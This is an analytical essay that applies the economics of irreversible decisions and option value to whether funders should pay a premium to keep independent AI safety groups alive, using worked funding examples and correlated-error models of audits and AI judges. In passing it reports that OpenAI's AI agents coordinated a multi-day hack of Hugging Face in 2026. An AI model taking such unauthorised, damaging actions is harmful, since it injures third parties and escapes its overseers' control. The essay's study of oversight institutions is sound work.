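# Irreversibility and Option Value in Preserving Independent AI Safety Institutions

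## What independent AI safety institutions are and how they can be lost

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through accident or misuse, and how people might prevent it. Many of its researchers work for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work in independent safety institutions, which are university groups and nonprofits that study AI risks and that no frontier lab owns or directs. Examples include the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy.

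These groups pay less than the labs and lose people to them. One argument for protecting them comes from the economics of irreversible decisions. If a group disappears, replacing it may take years, and nobody yet knows how badly the world will need it. Keeping it alive is therefore worth something beyond the papers it produces this year. Economists call this extra worth option value, the value of keeping a choice open when better information may arrive before anyone has to choose. On this argument, funders should pay a premium over what a group's present output would earn. The rival view is that the same money and people would reduce more risk inside the labs, where the models are.

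### What outside groups do that a lab's own team may not

The case for outside safety groups rests on who can stop safety research. It does not require doubting the sincerity of lab safety teams, which do serious research.

The difference shows most clearly in publication. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a result would look and rarely about whether it was right. The same person said that researchers don't start projects if they expect a refusal. A count of blocked papers would miss those projects. A former OpenAI researcher (possibly the same person) told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be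 than for discussion of its downsides. This evidence is thin and comes from one company, but any firm with a product to sell would have the same incentive.

The same incentive affects which questions researchers study. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, recalled being fairly well insulated from the company's commercial side, but suspected that this would be harder now. An outside group has no product launches that its research questions could delay.

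Outsiders can also check what a company says about itself. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation of the incident. Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that pays for much of Redwood's work, so it is hardly a neutral judge of Redwood's merits. Still, OpenAI could not have provided an independent check alone, because outsiders would have had trouble telling a thorough internal inquiry from a lenient one.

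A company can also rearrange its safety staff whenever it likes. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described this as part of a long series of departures and disbanded teams. Nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the merger, though it may have improved the research.

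Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models without answering to a lab, but they answer to a government whose priorities can change at an election, and they serve here only as a comparison. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. This body is harder to classify because no single lab would control it. It would still answer to the three companies that created it and whose conduct its standards cover, so it would not count as independent as the term is used here.

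### The parts of independence

A group can be independent in some ways but not others. The employer can reassign or dismiss a researcher, and the funder can decline to renew a grant. Whoever controls access to a model can withdraw that access, and whoever holds a right of review can delay or block publication. Independence also depends on where staff expect to work next, which is harder to observe. A researcher who hopes for a job at a lab in two years has a reason to be less critical of it, even if nobody there has asked for a favour.

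METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, is independent of the AI labs in some ways but not others. No lab employs its staff, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Transformer reported that METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs. METR itself began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. Other staff came from Coefficient Giving and related organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that dominates funding for AI safety.

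None of this shows that METR softens its findings. The people who spoke to Transformer generally thought that the field handled such tensions in good faith, and the essay's main complaint is that the appearance of a conflict remains. (The essay discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer belongs to the network it criticizes.) The example does show that asking which lab decision could stop a group's work, and how soon, is more useful than asking whether the group is independent.

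*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, published by Redwood in May 2026, gives an estimate of how much less outsiders know than lab employees. Buck's median guess is that an employee's private knowledge is as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck has an interest in outside work, and the guess leaves out the labs' advantage in computing power. The size of the handicap also depends on the pace of the field. A 2.5-month lead would be large if, as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer, three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere.

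### What universities and nonprofits each offer

The two main kinds of independent institution have different strengths, and losing one would not be the same as losing the other.

Universities offer intellectual autonomy, training for students and a public standing that took generations to build. Peer review is slow and often bad in computer science, but it puts work in front of people who do not already agree with it. Universities lack money and speed. The average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer, and a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips to train. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) adds that American universities are losing large amounts of federal funding. Students, however, are plentiful. Alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance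 with human values) seemed "very fringe" to most academics until recently, but it is now one of the most popular subjects in computer science departments.

Nonprofits emerged partly to avoid academic delays. They can start a project when a new model appears and post the results within weeks. They have more money than university groups and no product to protect. But federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so the nonprofits depend on a few donors. Many of their people also live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in mainstream venues. They said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, were too busy, and did not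 want to.

That closeness can let a lab's preferences spread without any money or contract. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computations piece by piece, has drawn a rush of young researchers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and traced it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics in natural language processing complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Hendrycks may be wrong about the merits of interpretability, but if he is even partly right about the source of the enthusiasm, the nonprofits are less independent than they appear from a list of employers and funders.

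### Four kinds of loss

The simplest kind of loss is closure. An institution runs out of money, or its university withdraws support, and the staff disperse. Some may continue safety research elsewhere, but the team and its agenda are gone. Closure is at least easy to see, which gives funders a chance to react.

Absorption happens when a group's people, agenda or funding move to a frontier lab, even if the group survives in name. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) opens with an early case from AI research generally. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup built out of his academic lab and joined the firm with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Technology firms have since found a way to hire a startup's leading staff without buying the company, which Schneier and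 Sanders call a "reverse-acquihire". A nonprofit is, if anything, more exposed to this than a startup, because it has no shareholders to pay or persuade and the lab needs only the consent of the people it wants to hire.

Senior staff can also leave one at a time, over years and for different employers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his move after nearly seven years at the funder now named Coefficient Giving. He had led its team investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and was leaving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His departure did not break up an institution, and he may do more good in the new job. This kind of loss is hard to resist because each person can have excellent reasons to go. The group keeps its name and goes on hiring, but it has lost the people who chose its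 questions and trained its newcomers.

A group can lose its independence without losing any staff if it comes to need a lab's models, computing credits or goodwill to function. It would still look healthy to an observer who counted its staff and papers. The only real test is whether it would publish a finding that the lab hated and could carry on afterwards, and such tests are rare.

The four can lead to one another. A group that has lost its senior people may rely more on a lab's help, and then find it natural to join the lab.

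### The position in 2026

Funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The largest AI safety grant it has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress.

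These totals don't all go to independent research institutions, and they come from a single funder whose judgment could change. Even so, a well-regarded nonprofit is unlikely to close in 2026 for lack of a donor, though university groups that rely on federal grants are in a weaker position. Coefficient Giving reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for staff. If staff are scarce, a premium helps only to the extent that money can attract and keep them.

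People disagree about how many of those people already work at the labs. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong from April 2026, describes the AI safety community as having gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. It estimates that Anthropic took the largest single share of "skill-weighted" safety talent, which counts people by ability as well as by number, in 2024 and a clear majority by 2026. The series offers no data for this estimate, so it is only an informed impression. It argues that talent should gather at Anthropic if the best plan is for Anthropic to lead the race and use its lead for safety, but that the concentration is bad if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, if profit or status biases its thinking, or if it has more good people than it can use well.

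The writer concluded that the community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". One commenter called this an exaggeration, since plenty of safety organisations are not Anthropic, and suggested that the real complaint was that too many of them are too friendly to it. Another reading in the comments was that groups without close ties to a frontier company have little influence. The person who proposed this thought it false for policy and forecasting but quite plausible for technical work. A different commenter objected that the strategy under discussion had belonged to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and never to the whole field. *Have we already lost?* argues in its third part that the answer is no, partly because most government institutes and lab safety teams still exist and many have grown.

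There are firmer numbers for AI researchers in general. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Their research tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. Schneier and Sanders report, from a model based on nearly seven million papers, that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

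That ratio compares two extreme groups and does not measure how many people leave. If one such veteran in 10,000 moved in a given year (an invented figure), the rate for young stars would be one in 100, and a department could sustain that loss for a long time.

Akcigit and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records and found that 68% of them worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The threshold for the top 1% of annual earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the academic threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left academia permanently published 65% fewer papers a year and took out far more patents.

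These figures are a limited guide to AI safety because the data stop before the boom that followed ChatGPT and because the study counts every employer other than a college or university as "industry." A Berkeley researcher who joined Redwood would count as having gone to industry. Most of the movement was plainly commercial, since the rise in departures came from young researchers joining large, long-established firms. But the study cannot distinguish researchers who left independent safety research from those who changed employers within it.

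Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, come closer to establishing cause and effect by comparing researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year to such moves. The publications that show a university group's worth can therefore also help firms hire its members away.

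Whether safety suffers when researchers leave for labs is a separate question. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* argues that a lab can offer a safety researcher stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators, and that a role aimed at a specific risk can reduce that risk even if the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous. On this view, a researcher's move to a lab reduces independence but may improve safety. The argument for a premium on independence therefore has to show that the independence lost was worth more than any safety gained.

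### The argument in premises

Spelled out, that argument needs the following claims.

1. Independent safety institutions do work that nobody can count on a lab's own team to do. They choose questions without regard to a product, publish unwelcome results and check what companies claim.
2. These groups are in real danger, whether from closure, absorption, the departure of senior staff or dependence on a lab.
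3. The world may need their work much more in future than it does now. Nobody yet knows when or how much, and better information will arrive in time for someone to act on it.
4. A lost group is hard to replace. Its successor would come late and without much of what the first group knew, and so would deliver only part of its value when the need arose.
5. Each further loss costs more than the one before, because fewer groups remain to cover the gap. An argument for a premium could survive without this claim, but the premium would be smaller.
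6. The surviving groups would be able to act when the need came. They would have enough access, computing power and freedom to find errors that the labs had missed, and they would not share the labs' blind spots.
7. Money can prevent the losses, and the same money and people would not reduce more risk inside the labs.

If all of this holds, funders should pay more for independent groups than their present output would justify.

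## How option value works when a loss cannot be undone

Economists first worked out this reasoning for forests and wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average, add everything up, and build if the total is positive. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no dislike of risk. Their method leaves out the value of being able to reconsider in ten years, which they lose if they fell the forest now.

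Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result in the same year. Their decision-maker chooses how much of a natural area to preserve now and how much to preserve later, and whatever she develops now stays developed. She doesn't yet know what the area will be worth later, but she may find out before she chooses again. Arrow and Fisher concluded that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in some important cases, lower the net benefit of development enough to justify restricting it.

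*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for this reasoning. The future value must be uncertain, the loss must be irreversible, and delay must offer a chance to learn something before the later decision, because otherwise there is no gain from delay.

The same reasoning applies to business investment, where the irreversible step is building a factory instead of felling a forest. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argued that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed this idea into a general theory for firms. In one of their simplest examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget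 sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $600. The firm should still wait, because waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money.

For an independent safety institution, the irreversible step is letting it close. Paying for another year is the equivalent of waiting.

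This kind of option value does not depend on risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected value for a safer outcome. The OECD chapter distinguishes it from another "option value" in environmental economics, the gap between what people would pay in advance for something and the benefit they can expect from it. That gap does depend on risk aversion. A funder who cares only about average results can ignore that gap but can still have good reason to delay an irreversible step.

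### A group that costs more than it produces

Economists call the extra value in the forest problem quasi-option value. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, write it as the advantage of preserving when the decision-maker can learn, minus that advantage when she can't. For a funder deciding whether to keep a group alive, this becomes:

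QOV = [L(keep) − L(close)] − [F(keep) − F(close)]

L is the expected value of a choice made now if the funder will learn how much it needs the group before choosing again. F is the expected value of the same choice if the funder must make the later decision now. Both assume the funder makes the best later decision it can. Once a group has closed for good, the funder can't act on what it learns about the group's value, so L(close) and F(close) are equal and the formula reduces to L(keep) − F(keep). This difference can't be negative, because the funder can always ignore what it learns.

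Suppose a group costs 10 per period to run, in the funder's unit of value. Its work is worth 6 now. Next period it will be worth 40 if a serious need for it appears, which has a probability of 0.2, and 6 otherwise. Nobody can rebuild the group once it has closed, and there is no discounting, so a gain next period counts as much as a gain today.

| Plan | Now | Next period, need appears (0.2) | Next period, no need (0.8) | Expected total |
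| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the group now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund both periods regardless | −4 | +30 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Fund now, continue only if the need appears | −4 | +30 | 0 | +2 |

Committing now to fund the group in both periods loses 4 now and gains an expected 2.8 next period (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 4), for a total of −1.2, so a funder who had to decide everything today would close the group. A funder who can wait to decide about the second period loses the same 4 now but gains an expected 6 next period (0.2 × 30), for a total of +2, and should keep the group open. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two totals, 2 − (−1.2) = 3.2.

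The 3.2 comes entirely from being able to stop. Four times out of five the need doesn't appear, and the funder avoids a second loss of 4 (0.8 × 4 = 3.2). This weakens option value as an argument for permanent support. A funder who would renew the grant anyway, out of loyalty or because ending it would be embarrassing, is following the plan worth −1.2 and, on these numbers, should close the group today.

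Option value changes the decision only if the chance of a serious need is between about 0.13 and 0.24. Above that range, the group would be worth funding in both periods even without any learning, and below it, the group wouldn't be worth keeping even with learning. The range is fairly narrow given how little anyone knows about the real probability.

Getting ordinary values right can matter more than option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty did justify more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than estimating the conventional values correctly. The same is true of the invented group. If its everyday work were worth 8 instead of 6, funding both periods regardless would be worth +2.4, which would justify the grant without option value. A funder should probably check whether it has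 undervalued the group's current work before estimating the chance of a future emergency.

The OECD chapter warns that quasi-option value is the gain from making the decision properly, not a separate benefit to add to the others. The plan worth +2 already includes the saving from being able to stop, so a funder who added 3.2 to that 2 would count the saving twice.

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms often stay in business for long periods despite operating losses, and explained this partly by the value of keeping the option to carry on. Moel and Tufano tested the theory on mines and found strong evidence that the costs of opening and closing made owners slow to do either. But the decision to shut a mine also depended on how the firm's other mines and businesses were doing. A university under financial pressure could likewise close a safety group for reasons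 unrelated to the group's future value.

Research doesn't always fit this pattern. Weeds's *‘Reverse Hysteresis’* (1999) models a firm whose research project has unpredictable results and an uncertain market. The firm may abandon the project quickly as its profitability declines, sometimes while expected profits are still positive. A commercial research project differs from a safety group, but the result is a reason not to assume that uncertainty always favours keeping research going.

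### Why the two option values differ

The forest literature and the investment literature both measure the value of waiting, but their results often differ. In 2000 Anthony Fisher, who had written with Arrow, argued that the two measures were equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) identified flaws in his proof. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) then derived the exact relation between the two measures.

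Traeger describes quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that the decision-maker preserves. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of preserving, given that the decision-maker will learn. It equals the best result available to someone who can wait and learn, minus the best result available to someone who must choose now or never.

In the example, a funder who can wait and learn keeps the group, reconsiders later, and gets 2, while a funder who faces a now-or-never choice closes it and gets 0. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore 2. The quasi-option value is 3.2, which is higher by 1.2, the expected loss from funding the group regardless. Keeping the group is better than closing it only if learning is worth more than that loss.

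The two numbers also call for different decision rules, which Traeger set out in the paper's working version, *What's the Option?* (2013). If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the decision-maker should wait. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough by itself. It has to be added to what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the worth of being able to take the irreversible step later even if no news arrives. The decision-maker should wait if the sum exceeds the net gain from taking that step now. In the example, the simple option value is zero because a funder who had kept the group for the first period and expected no news would plan to keep it for the second as well. Closing the group now has a net gain of 1.2 over funding it regardless of the news. The quasi-option value of 3.2 is larger, so the funder should wait.

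If the probability of a serious need is lowered to 0.1, the quasi-option value is 3. But keeping the group has an expected value of −1 even with learning (−4 + 0.1 × 30), so the funder should close it, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. An advocate could truthfully report a large quasi-option value for a group that wasn't worth saving, so anyone who sees "option value" in a funding argument should ask which of the two is meant.

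Traeger gives another example, in which a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so its expected profit today is 1. Waiting to learn the payoff avoids the bad outcome but delays the profit, which makes it worth less. Waiting is better only if a unit of value next period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit now. Below that level, going ahead today is right even though the quasi-option value is still positive.

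Quasi-option value also differs from the price a funder should pay for a forecast. In the original example, with a probability of 0.2, a funder that couldn't learn the answer in time would close the group and get 0, so learning it raises the funder's result by only 2. To get 3.2, we have to assume that the funder would keep the group whether or not it could learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value and the value of information in the whole decision are distinct, though linked by a bound. Attanasi and Montesano find that quasi-option value is never the smaller of the two.

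### When information comes too late, or only from acting

In the example, the funder was certain to learn whether it needed the group before it had to decide again. Attanasi and Montesano instead let that information arrive with probability q. With that change, keeping the group is worth −1.2 + 3.2q, which is positive only if q is above 0.375. If the funder's chance of finding out in time is lower than that, it should close the group now.

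It's hard to say whether AI safety meets that standard. Useful news might be a serious fault that a lab's own team had missed, or several years in which outside checks found nothing important. The Hugging Face hack was useful in this way because it gave outsiders something specific to investigate. But if the first clear sign of trouble is a catastrophe, the information comes too late to affect the decisions that mattered. Fast progress makes this worse by leaving less time to act on a warning.

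Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives over time, whatever the decision-maker does. But sometimes it comes only from acting. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Attanasi and Montesano review work from 1984 by Miller and Lad and by Freeman, who showed that if only development can reveal its own consequences, it is best to develop at least a small part of the land, because preserving all of it would mean never learning what those consequences are.

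Some of the disagreement over where safety researchers should work is about whether they get more done at a lab and whether they stay willing to criticise it. Both are difficult to learn unless some researchers go. This supports letting some of them move and watching what happens. It gives much less support to moving nearly everyone, since a small trial might provide most of the same information while leaving the independent groups in place.

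Independent groups can also produce information about whether such groups are needed. METR's tests of frontier models, for example, help people outside the labs judge how capable the models have become. If a group like METR closed, funders would be less able to learn whether they needed the others. The simple model leaves this out, so it probably understates the case for keeping groups that produce such information.

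The theory is more reliable for a single institution than for the whole field. Henry modelled an all-or-nothing choice, and Arrow and Fisher assumed linear benefits, which also made it best to either preserve everything or develop everything. Deciding whether to keep one institution open is roughly that kind of choice. Deciding how many to fund is a matter of degree, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions needed changing when the decision-maker could choose any level of development. Later economists have argued about how often the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it does so more widely than people had recognised, but not when decision-makers are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

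### When the loss is cheap to reverse

Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD chapter points out that farmland can become forest again, but that the new forest may look like the old one and have a different ecology. Similarly, a research group might return with a similar name and budget but different people.

If a funder could recreate the whole group instantly and at no extra cost, it would have no reason to keep paying for the group until it was needed. It could close the group, avoid the loss of 4, and reopen it if the need appeared, for an expected gain of 6 instead of 2. Real replacements would be slower and worse, and the size of any justified premium depends heavily on how much. Calling a closure "irreversible" therefore doesn't settle much until someone has estimated the cost, speed and quality of a replacement.

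### Money spent on preservation is irreversible too

Closing the group is irreversible, but so is spending a grant on this year's salaries. If the group is never needed, the funder can't get the money back and use it for something else.

The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy. One side wants to wait for better science before spending heavily on cutting emissions, because nobody can recover that spending if warming turns out to be mild. But warming continues in the meantime and may do permanent damage. Both acting and waiting remove options, so the irreversibility of one is not enough reason to choose the other.

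Environmental protection can itself be the irreversible investment. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility mainly favours smaller programmes than would be chosen if the future were ignored. One exception he found is that when expanding a programme later carries a fixed cost, the best size now may be larger, smaller or the same. This is relevant to research groups because starting a new one later could be much more expensive than adding people to an existing one.

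Ordinary people also seem to value waiting before they commit. In a survey described in the OECD chapter, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated that people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more before committing at over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement itself. The sample was small, and findings about a lake may not apply to a research field, but in this case option value counted against spending money on protection immediately.

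This can change the answer for the invented group. The plan was worth +2 on the assumption that 10 units of money would be worth exactly 10 if spent elsewhere. Suppose instead that a funder who closes the group can save this period's 10 until next period. With probability 0.25, an opportunity then arises to turn the 10 into 22 units of value, and otherwise the money is still worth 10. Saving it has an expected gain of 3 (0.25 × 12). If next period's budget is separate and can't go to the new opportunity, closing the group is now the better choice, by 3 to 2. The group's own option value is the same as before, but the funder now also counts the option it gives up by paying for the group.

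How much flexibility a funder gives up by keeping the group depends on its budget. A funder with plenty of unspent money gives up very little, because it can still pay for whatever turns up next year. Coefficient Giving may often be in that position, but a small donor is not. People are harder to hold in reserve than money, because a researcher who spends this year at a nonprofit can't spend the same year at a lab. Since staff are already scarce, keeping the group may limit where researchers can work more than it limits other grants.

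The alternative, putting people and money into safety work at the labs, also has option value. A lab team has access to the newest models and can start work on a new danger as soon as it appears. Its value, like an independent group's, may be very uncertain today and very high later. Staff who have spent years inside a lab may also know things about its systems that outsiders could not learn quickly.

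An option is worth most to whoever can use it. A funder that supports an independent group and then learns that the danger lies elsewhere can change its next grant. If researchers join a lab, the lab decides what they work on next and may move them for commercial reasons. People should give that flexibility nearly full value if they trust the lab to redirect its safety staff well, and much less if they don't.

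## Why each further loss might cost more than the last

The group in the earlier funding example stood alone, so its value didn't depend on how many similar groups existed. In practice, that number matters. If five groups test AI models, the field may get by after losing one, but losing the last would leave nobody to do the testing. Supporters of a premium often say that the harm from losing groups is convex, meaning that each further loss does more harm than the one before.

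The claim that each further loss is worse than the last could mean any of three things. With fewer groups, an error is more likely to get past all of them. A field that shrinks too far may also stop working because it can no longer hire, train newcomers or review its own papers. And replacing lost groups quickly may cost disproportionately more than replacing them slowly. These claims need different evidence, and a funder could accept one and reject the others.

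### Fewer independent checks

Suppose several outside groups examine a new AI model that has a dangerous flaw. If each group has a 40% chance of missing the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all n groups miss it is 0.4^n.

| Groups left | Chance that all miss the flaw | Increase from the latest loss (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0% | |
| 4 | 2.6% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 3.8 |
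| 2 | 16% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 40% | 24 |
| 0 | 100% | 60 |

Each loss adds 2.5 times as much risk as the one before. This is a weaker reason for early action than it looks, because the first loss adds little risk. Going from five groups to four multiplies the chance of a miss by 2.5, but raises it by only 1.5 percentage points. On these numbers, the growing risk is a reason to protect the last two or three groups and to worry much less about the drop from five to four.

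The fifth group is worth more if the others might disappear too. Suppose each group has a 70% chance of still existing when the flaw appears. Each then has a 42% chance of catching it (0.7 × 0.6), and the chance that nobody does is 0.58^n. That is 6.6% if the field starts with five groups and 11.3% if it starts with four, so the fifth group now reduces the risk by 4.8 points instead of 1.5. But an extra group provides this protection only if the groups tend to close for unrelated reasons, and several could close at once if a funder they share changed its mind.

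The jump from 40% to 100% at the bottom of the table is misleading if the lab's own safety team is also checking. If that team counts as one of the checks, losing the last outside group raises the risk from 16% to 40%. Whether the team should count depends on what the lab would do with an unwelcome finding.

The calculation also assumes that every group is looking for the same flaw. If five groups study five different dangers, losing any one of them leaves one danger unstudied, and the fifth loss does no more harm than the first. METR, Redwood and Epoch AI, for example, are only partial substitutes for one another. A funder should therefore count the groups that could catch a particular kind of flaw. Even in a field with dozens of institutions, that number might be one or two, in which case losing one more would sharply raise the chance of missing the flaw.

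### Common blind spots

Groups with similar training and tools will probably make some of the same mistakes. Let b be the probability that a flaw falls into a common blind spot, a class of error that every group misses. If the groups still miss other flaws independently, the chance that all of them miss this one is

b + (1 − b) × 0.4^n

Engineers use the same formula for backup parts that can all fail from one cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) applied it to AI audits in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* and pointed out that adding reviewers with the same blind spot can never bring the risk below b.

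If b, the chance that a flaw falls in the groups' common blind spot, is 0.2, five groups all miss the flaw about 21% of the time, three miss it 25% of the time, and one misses it 52% of the time. These rates are higher than in the fully independent case partly because each group is individually worse, missing 52% of flaws instead of 40%. If each group still misses 40%, with half of those misses in the common blind spot, five groups all miss the flaw 20% of the time and two miss it 25% of the time. Losing a group adds less risk the more it duplicates the others, so losing three of these five adds about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 if the groups were fully independent.

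A group that doesn't share the blind spot is far more valuable than another that does. The five groups described earlier have a 21% chance of missing the flaw. Adding a sixth of the same kind lowers this to 20.3%, while adding a different kind of group, which misses 40% of flaws independently of what the others miss, lowers it to 8.3%. One ordinary group and one different group together do as well as five ordinary ones. Even an outsider that caught only one flaw in twenty would lower the five groups' chance of a miss more than any number of additional similar groups.

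This assumes the outsider shares no blind spots with the rest, which is optimistic. As Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, some problems are hard for everybody, so even reviewers with nothing obvious in common will sometimes fail together.

Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can fail together. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the 27 versions tested failed together far more often than independence would predict. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce these shared failures.

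AI models that judge other models' answers have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine such judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though some of these could be mistakes in the answer key. If the judges' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), estimates how many independent votes n judges are equivalent to, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to 2.6.

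*SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helped more than adding another from a family already included, but different families still shared many errors.

Nobody knows how correlated the errors of different research groups are. The correlation could be lower than it is for AI judges, since people can notice that everyone is using the same method and deliberately try another. But if several groups use the same few AI models to do their checking, they will share those models' errors even if they have different funders.

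Separate organisations can also share a testing set-up. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. A fault in the shared procedure could have misled all ten members of the network.

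This suggests paying to preserve a variety of groups before paying to preserve a larger number of them. A university group with an unfashionable method and a modest publication record might deserve a larger premium than a fourth nonprofit whose staff trained at the other three. The same reasoning can favour a lab's safety team, whose inside access may give it the most unusual view of any group. Some evidence suggests that labs and outsiders miss different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that testers at the British and American government institutes found safety issues that developers then fixed before release.

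### When a field becomes too small

A field may also need a critical mass to sustain itself, most obviously because of hiring. A researcher who falls out with a manager or loses a grant can move to another group if there are ten independent employers, but if there is only one, they have to join a lab or leave the field. Knowing this, a cautious person might choose the lab from the start.

Training suffers more slowly. Newcomers learn from senior researchers, who can supervise only so many people. A university department that loses its only professor in the subject may keep producing graduates for several years before the supply stops, so the damage may not show up in staff numbers until later.

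Peer review needs readers who understand the work but don't have a stake in it. An editor can find three such readers in a field of 500 people, but in a field of 15, nearly everyone is a co-author, friend or rival of the person who wrote the paper.

Having fewer independent groups could also make people less willing to dissent. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If a lab cuts off one critical group out of ten, the other nine can repeat the test and complain, but if it cuts off the only one, the criticism may stop. The last group would know this and might soften its reports without being asked.

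These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't establish how large the critical mass is. It could also be quite different for hiring than for peer review.

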